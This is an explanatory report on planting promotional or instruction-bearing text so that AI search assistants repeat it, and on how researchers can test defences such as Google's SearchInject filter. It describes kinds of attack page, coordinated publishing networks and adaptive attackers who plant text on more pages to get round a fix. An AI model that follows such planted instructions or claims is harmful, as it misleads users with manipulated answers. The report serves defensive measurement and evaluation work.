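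The network kept publishing after public exposure. On 15 March, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a made-up product within days, and regulators later began a campaign against such marketing. The number of core Bilibili accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall, but the share of their paid articles with titles promising a ranking, the format shown in the broadcast, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles phrased as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%.

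The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, then switched to other articles within days. Some of the new articles warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading before giving the client's "real" position. Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the network was evading enforcement or its customers wanted something different. A filter that looked for ranked lists would have missed the new articles. They therefore recommend examining accounts and their connections, and not counting pages from one coordinated group as independent evidence. These checks would still miss a single comment by an otherwise ordinary account.

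### Google's paper on keeping planted pages out

In November, five Google researchers and a colleague at Harvard published a defence that removes suspicious pages before the answering model reads them. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, give each retrieved page a risk score based on three measurements:

- r, how relevant the page is to the question
- a, how much it resembles search spam, for example by repeating search terms
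- i, how likely it is to contain an instruction to a model

The score also uses the products a × r and i × r, so signs of spam or instructions can count differently on a highly relevant page. The system discards every page whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and replaces it with lower-ranked pages until it has ten.

The researchers tested this on 5,183 scientific abstracts, using 300 questions and three search methods. For each question, they made four kinds of attack page, all containing an instruction. One had a title stuffed with search terms, one opened with a summary written for the question, one copied a relevant abstract, and one hid search terms in its metadata.

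Exposure fell from 94.1% to 15.8% for the search method most vulnerable to attackers. Across all three methods, it fell by between 83.2% and 83.7%. The quality of ordinary search results hardly changed. The system wrongly removed about 0.6% of clean results, slightly above the 0.5% limit used to set the threshold.

This is a large reduction with little downside, but the attackers could not adapt, and the researchers had used all four kinds of page while developing the defence. Some instructions were also much harder to catch than others. With one search method, exposure remained at 50.0% for instructions phrased like questions about sentiment and 47.6% for conversational requests.

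The reduction in exposure also does not show that fewer attacks succeeded. In a smaller test, the filter removed 83 of 104 attack pages. But even without the filter, there was no confirmed case of the two small models that wrote the answers following a planted instruction, so the test could not show a drop in successful attacks.

Search Engine Journal covered the work in December under the headline *Google Published New Research On Blocking GEO AI SEO Spam*, which is broader than the experiment. Zhou and colleagues did not test pages that made a false or promotional claim but contained no instruction, and they did not test the filter in Google Search.

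Their results suggest why such pages would be hard to filter. A page that only praises a restaurant should score low on i, so the filter would rely mostly on a. When the researchers filtered on signs of spam alone, average exposure fell to 14.4%, but the ranking score for ordinary results dropped by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 80 times the loss with the full system. A sentence like the one about Sol Azteca may also show few signs of spam when it appears in a genuine Reddit thread.

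## Testing how much susceptibility remains after a fix

Zhou and colleagues could not show that their filter reduced successful attacks, because no attack in that test had succeeded without it. To test a fix, researchers have to start with an attack that works, then measure which attacks still succeed once the fix is in place and the attacker knows about it. No published study appears to have done this for a fix to image-based manipulation in AI search.

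### Four conditions

The researchers would ask the same questions before and after the fix, under four conditions:

1. Nothing planted.
2. The original trick, such as a picture containing words that promote an invented restaurant.
3. The same content on another carrier, such as a caption or a forum comment.
4. An adaptive attack with a stated budget.

An image can contain an instruction to the model or just a claim. The test should measure these separately because a fix for one may miss the other.

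The budget should cover how many pages and accounts the attacker may use, how many questions they may ask the system, how long they have and what they know about the fix. Money alone is a poor measure, since $140 would buy about 130 posts at the rate the Fudan team paid. The attacker also needs to see the system's answers and revise the attack in response, as the attacker in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) does. The attacker should practise on one set of questions and be scored on another, so that the result doesn't depend on a few familiar questions.

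Everything except the fix has to stay the same between the tests before and after it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable. For example, a rate for single attempts before a fix can't be compared with a rate for the best of 15 attempts after it.

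The researchers should also record whether each answer endorses the planted claim, mentions it with a warning or leaves it out. After the BBC's hot-dog story, ChatGPT named Thomas Germain but dismissed his claim as false. If the researchers counted every answer containing his name as a successful attack, they would include this one, even though ChatGPT did what a user would want.

### Reading the results

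Each row in this table compares the results after the fix with those before it.

| Original trick | Same content, other carrier | Adaptive attack | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | The fix doesn't work, or this product doesn't have it |
| Falls | No change | No change | The fix covers only the original carrier |
| Falls | Falls | Little change | The fix stops familiar attacks, but this budget is enough to get round it |
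| Falls | Falls | Falls | The fix reduces susceptibility to attackers with this budget |

For a plain claim in a forum comment, a fix that only inspects images should produce the second row.

The condition with nothing planted is a check on all four readings. If a real restaurant's mention rate falls in that condition too, something else has changed. The system may be searching less often, or the restaurant may have closed.

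Suppose a real restaurant appears in 38% of answers with planted text and 20% without it. After the fix, the rates are 28% and 10%. Both rates have fallen by 10 percentage points, so the planted text still adds 18 points. Comparing only the rates with planted text would wrongly suggest that the fix had made the text less effective.

### A fix and the attacker's reply

With an invented name, the calculation is simpler because the rate without planted text should be close to zero. Suppose planted text reaches the answering model in 60% of runs, and the model repeats the name in half of those. The mention rate is

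0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

A fix then halves the second factor, perhaps by making the model more cautious about a name that appears in only one place:

0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

The attacker responds by planting the text on more pages, which raises exposure to 90%:

0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225

The fix halved the success rate of the original attack, but users now face a success rate of 22.5%, which is three quarters of the rate before the fix.

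That comparison slightly understates the fix's effect, because the attacker could have planted more pages before the fix too. Against the old version, the larger campaign would have succeeded at a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the fix halves its success as well. The researchers should therefore run the adaptive attack on both versions. The 22.5% success rate after the fix is the residual susceptibility, and the drop from 45% is the fix's effect on that attack.

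An increase in exposure this large is plausible for some systems, judging by the tests in which Zhang and colleagues added text to more pages. But the example assumes that the extra pages are as persuasive as the first, and with OmniThink they were less persuasive.

Small changes also take many answers to detect. By the usual standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes about 120 independent answers from each version, and detecting a fall from 30% to 22.5% takes about 540. A test with 50 answers per version could easily miss either change.

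### What zero successes prove

Suppose an attack fails in all 60 trials after the fix. If the trials are independent, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The bound is much weaker for small tests. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, calculate that a source which fails to appear in three attempts could still have a true rate as high as 63%.

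An attacker may be content with 5%. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A seller of supplements whose topic attracts 10,000 questions a month would appear in about 500 answers.

Real trials are seldom independent. If the researchers plant one page and the search engine fails to index it, the attack fails on all 60 questions for the same reason, and the researchers learn almost nothing about the model. Stored copies shared between users can also link the outcomes of different trials. Questions asked on the same day share the same version of the product and mostly the same search results.

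Mehri and colleagues give a formula for one kind of dependence, in which each observation of a question resembles the previous one. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a made-up correlation of 0.5, 60 observations are worth about 20, and the upper bound after no successes rises from 5% to about 14%.

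Adding questions doesn't necessarily make a test more reliable. In a simulation by Mehri and colleagues, conditions on each day affected every question, but the 95% confidence intervals ignored differences between days. The intervals contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions but only 16% of the time with 1,600, because they had become much narrower without becoming more accurate. Using several separate planted pages, and testing on several days both before and after the fix, is therefore more important than asking a very large number of questions.

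### Ordinary error

AI systems repeat false claims that the researchers never planted. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about false claims shortly before publishing its articles on those claims. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that began in February.

A few days later, some of the answers were correct, often citing Full Fact, while others were still wrong. If a company had installed a fix in that time, a simple before-and-after test would have made the fix look responsible for corrections that probably came from the new articles.

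These claims were already circulating online, and other people may have spread some of them deliberately. In a live test, "nothing planted" therefore means only that the researchers planted nothing. Errors in this condition include both ordinary mistakes and the effects of other people's planting, so only the errors beyond these should be attributed to the attack.

The baseline also has to come from the same questions as the rest of the test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reviewed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. In its August analysis, Full Fact had asked about false claims in circulation, so more errors were to be expected.

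Published error rates can't replace the missing figure, because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues measured the share of individual claims in Google's overviews that the cited pages don't support. A study by 22 public broadcasters, including DW, which reported the results, found that four AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Its journalists judged sourcing and context as well as accuracy. Neither figure can be meaningfully subtracted from the success rate of a planted restaurant.

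Error rates can also change sharply between two tests. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated false claims almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, attributes this to the chatbots' new use of web search. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%, an increase the audit did not explain. If a fix for planted text had been introduced in the middle of that year, the error rate could have risen even if the fix worked well.

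### Simulated search and the live web

Researchers can insert planted text into search results before an agent receives them, as Zhang and colleagues did with GeoStorm, or publish it on real websites.

| | Simulated search | Live web |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Leaves out indexing, moderation and the ranking of new pages | Includes all of these |
| Control | Researchers know what text reached the agent and can repeat the question under every condition | Researchers usually see only the answer and its citations |
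| Harm | No public page changes | Other people and AI systems may read the text, and copies can outlast it |
| Products | Only systems whose search results researchers can intercept | Any public product |

Zhang and colleagues ruled out live publication on ethical grounds, while Liu and colleagues published only on low-risk subjects and told affected companies about the weaknesses they had found. An invented spacecraft technique is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a false claim that a drug is safe could, so researchers shouldn't publish one however carefully they plan to remove it afterward.

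Researchers could avoid some of the trade-off by combining live tests with a simulation. They would publish harmless invented names to measure how often a live service retrieves or cites new text, and use the simulation to test claims about drugs or investments. They could then estimate the mention rate by multiplying the live exposure rate by the simulated rate of mentions given exposure. This estimate is valid only if conditions in the two tests match. If the live service uses 25-word snippets and the simulation supplies whole pages, the estimate won't apply to either system. Exposure for a harmless topic may also differ from exposure for a drug.

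The four conditions are also harder to compare in live tests. A simulation can run the same question with and without planted text within minutes, but once a comment is public, researchers can't run the question on a web without it. They would have to use matched topics and assign them to conditions at random. Topics that look similar can behave very differently, as the Fudan team's ten invented everyday subjects did, so each condition needs a good number of them. Topics tested after the fix also need new names, so that answers can't draw on text planted before it.

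### Repeated runs on a changing product

The same question can produce different sources minutes apart. Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days, and used the Jaccard index to compare the websites it cited. The average overlap was 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between runs on different days, so most of the variation was present within a single occasion.

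With one run a day, researchers can't tell this random variation from a real change in the pages a service uses. In eight rounds of Google AI Overviews, 45.7% of the websites that appeared for a question in one round were missing from the next. Mehri and colleagues estimate that only about 4.5% had really dropped out, while the rest didn't appear that time. They had not finished their internal review of that estimate, but with answers this variable, one would expect true dropout to be lower than observed dropout. If a planted page disappears the day after a fix, it may well reappear an hour later. To measure the random variation, researchers need to run each question at least twice on each occasion.

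If a test counts a success whenever a page appears at least once, running it for longer will tend to produce more successes. In another set of overviews, the average website appeared for a question in 19.3% of rounds, but 71.7% appeared at least once in 11 to 13 rounds. A test that ran for one week before the fix and two weeks after it would therefore find more successes afterwards even if nothing had changed.

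Product updates are harder to deal with because companies may change a model, a search index or a filter without saying so. Liu and colleagues expect their exact rates to drift for this reason. Researchers can record whatever version the service reports, keep asking a fixed set of control questions, and run the same test on a service that hasn't received the fix. A sudden change in that service's results would suggest that something on the web had changed. None of these steps would separate the effect of an image fix from that of a new model released in the same update. Separating them would require simultaneous access to two versions that differ only in the fix.

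New pages also take time to appear in AI search answers. The services that cited the Fudan team's posts took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so, and a test that stopped after two days could mistake slow indexing for an effective fix. The researchers could first ask the service about an invented name that appears on each page, and begin the main questions only after its answer shows that it has found the page. They should also report how many pages the service never found, because leaving those out would overstate what an ordinary publisher can achieve.

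Cleaning up takes longer than deleting the posts, because services can keep citing deleted pages for days. Responsible testers would keep asking the services about the invented names until the names had been absent from answers for some time, and would plan for those weeks from the start. After the measurements were over, they would also keep a public page that lists the names and clearly identifies them as invented.

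A modest test might ask 40 questions twice a day for a week, giving 560 answers for each condition and version, or 4,480 in all. Those 560 answers are close to the 540 independent answers needed to detect a fall from 30% to 22.5%, but repeated questions aren't independent, so a real study would need more topics or more weeks. The Fudan team collected 2,100 answers in its second experiment, so a university group could do this work.

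### What outsiders can't see

An outsider can measure the mention rate but usually not the two factors behind it. In the worked example, an outsider could see the rate fall from 30% to 15% without knowing whether the fix had kept planted text from reaching the model or made the model less likely to repeat it. The difference matters because an attacker can respond to the first kind of fix by planting text on more pages, and to the second by writing more persuasive text.

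Some services return data that seems to solve this problem. Perplexity's API, for instance, returns a "search results" field as well as a list of citations. Mehri and colleagues planned a study on the assumption that this field showed what Perplexity had retrieved. They then checked 77 responses from July 2026 and found that the field matched the citation list in every one. They withdrew the design because all 1,150 pages in the field were cited, so it didn't show which pages the system had read but not cited.

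An earlier internal study at Mehri and colleagues' company had noted that the two fields were identical, but later documents cited it as evidence of a retrieval field and left out that caveat. The researchers don't know whether Perplexity always returns matching lists in both fields or did so only for their questions.

Gemini's API showed the same pattern in 179 responses, and the data from Google's AI Overviews contained only one list. ChatGPT's consumer interface returned two different lists, but only 5 of the 604 pages it cited were among the 1,481 in its search results, so those results can't be the pool it chose from. The API that Chen and Koudas used gave more information, including pages that ChatGPT had consulted but not cited. Even a list of consulted pages may not show which passages reached the model.

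Citations are a poor proxy for exposure because the system selects them along with the answer. Suppose the model receives the planted text in 60 of 100 runs and repeats the invented name in 30 of those 60. The system cites the planted page in 36 answers, including 27 of the 30 that repeat the name. An outsider who treats citation as exposure would calculate a mention rate of 27 ÷ 36 = 75%, but the true rate among exposed runs is 30 ÷ 60 = 50%. If the company then changed how many links it displays, the 75% figure could change even if the model repeated the name just as often.

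Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells AI visibility measurements, so they have an interest in how people judge such figures. But their findings count against their own product, and one planned test led them to change its specification.

They suggest that website owners could use server logs, which record a visit before the AI writes its answer. This helps with pages the researchers control, but they can't see Reddit's logs. A visit is also an unreliable sign of what the model read, because the model may have used a stored copy of the page.

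### What companies would have to disclose

To run the full test, outside researchers would need to know what the fix does, which products received it and when. A company's statement that it has "improved its protections" isn't enough, because a fix for uploaded pictures may not apply to pictures found through search. If the company releases the fix gradually, researchers also need to know which version produced each answer.

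Testers would also need a record of each run, which the system would have to write before it produced the answer. The record should contain the searches the system made, the passages it retrieved, what each filter removed and the exact text that the answering model received, including text extracted from images. It should also give the age of any stored copy of a page, with an option to fetch the page again. Current disclosure falls well short of this. Of the 179 Gemini responses that Mehri and colleagues examined, 108 listed no search queries.

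A company could help most by providing a private test version of its search product, with the fix switched on or off, in which researchers can add text to retrieved pages without publishing it. Researchers could then run all four conditions on the same questions at the same time. This would remove most of the problems with drift, clean-up and harm, though measuring exposure for newly published pages would still require a small live test.

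Companies can reasonably object to releasing all this publicly, because detailed records from a commercial filter would give supplement sellers the kind of feedback that helped an attacker get past GuardRAG. Companies could instead give the records to auditors, who would publish the rates, the budget and the test design but not the text that succeeded. Full Fact supports giving independent auditors access to companies' systems, and says Microsoft's head of AI recently told the BBC there was broad agreement on the idea.

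Without that access, outsiders could still measure the overall mention rate if companies published the date and scope of each fix. Researchers would at least know which answers came before the fix, and neither detail would help an attacker much.
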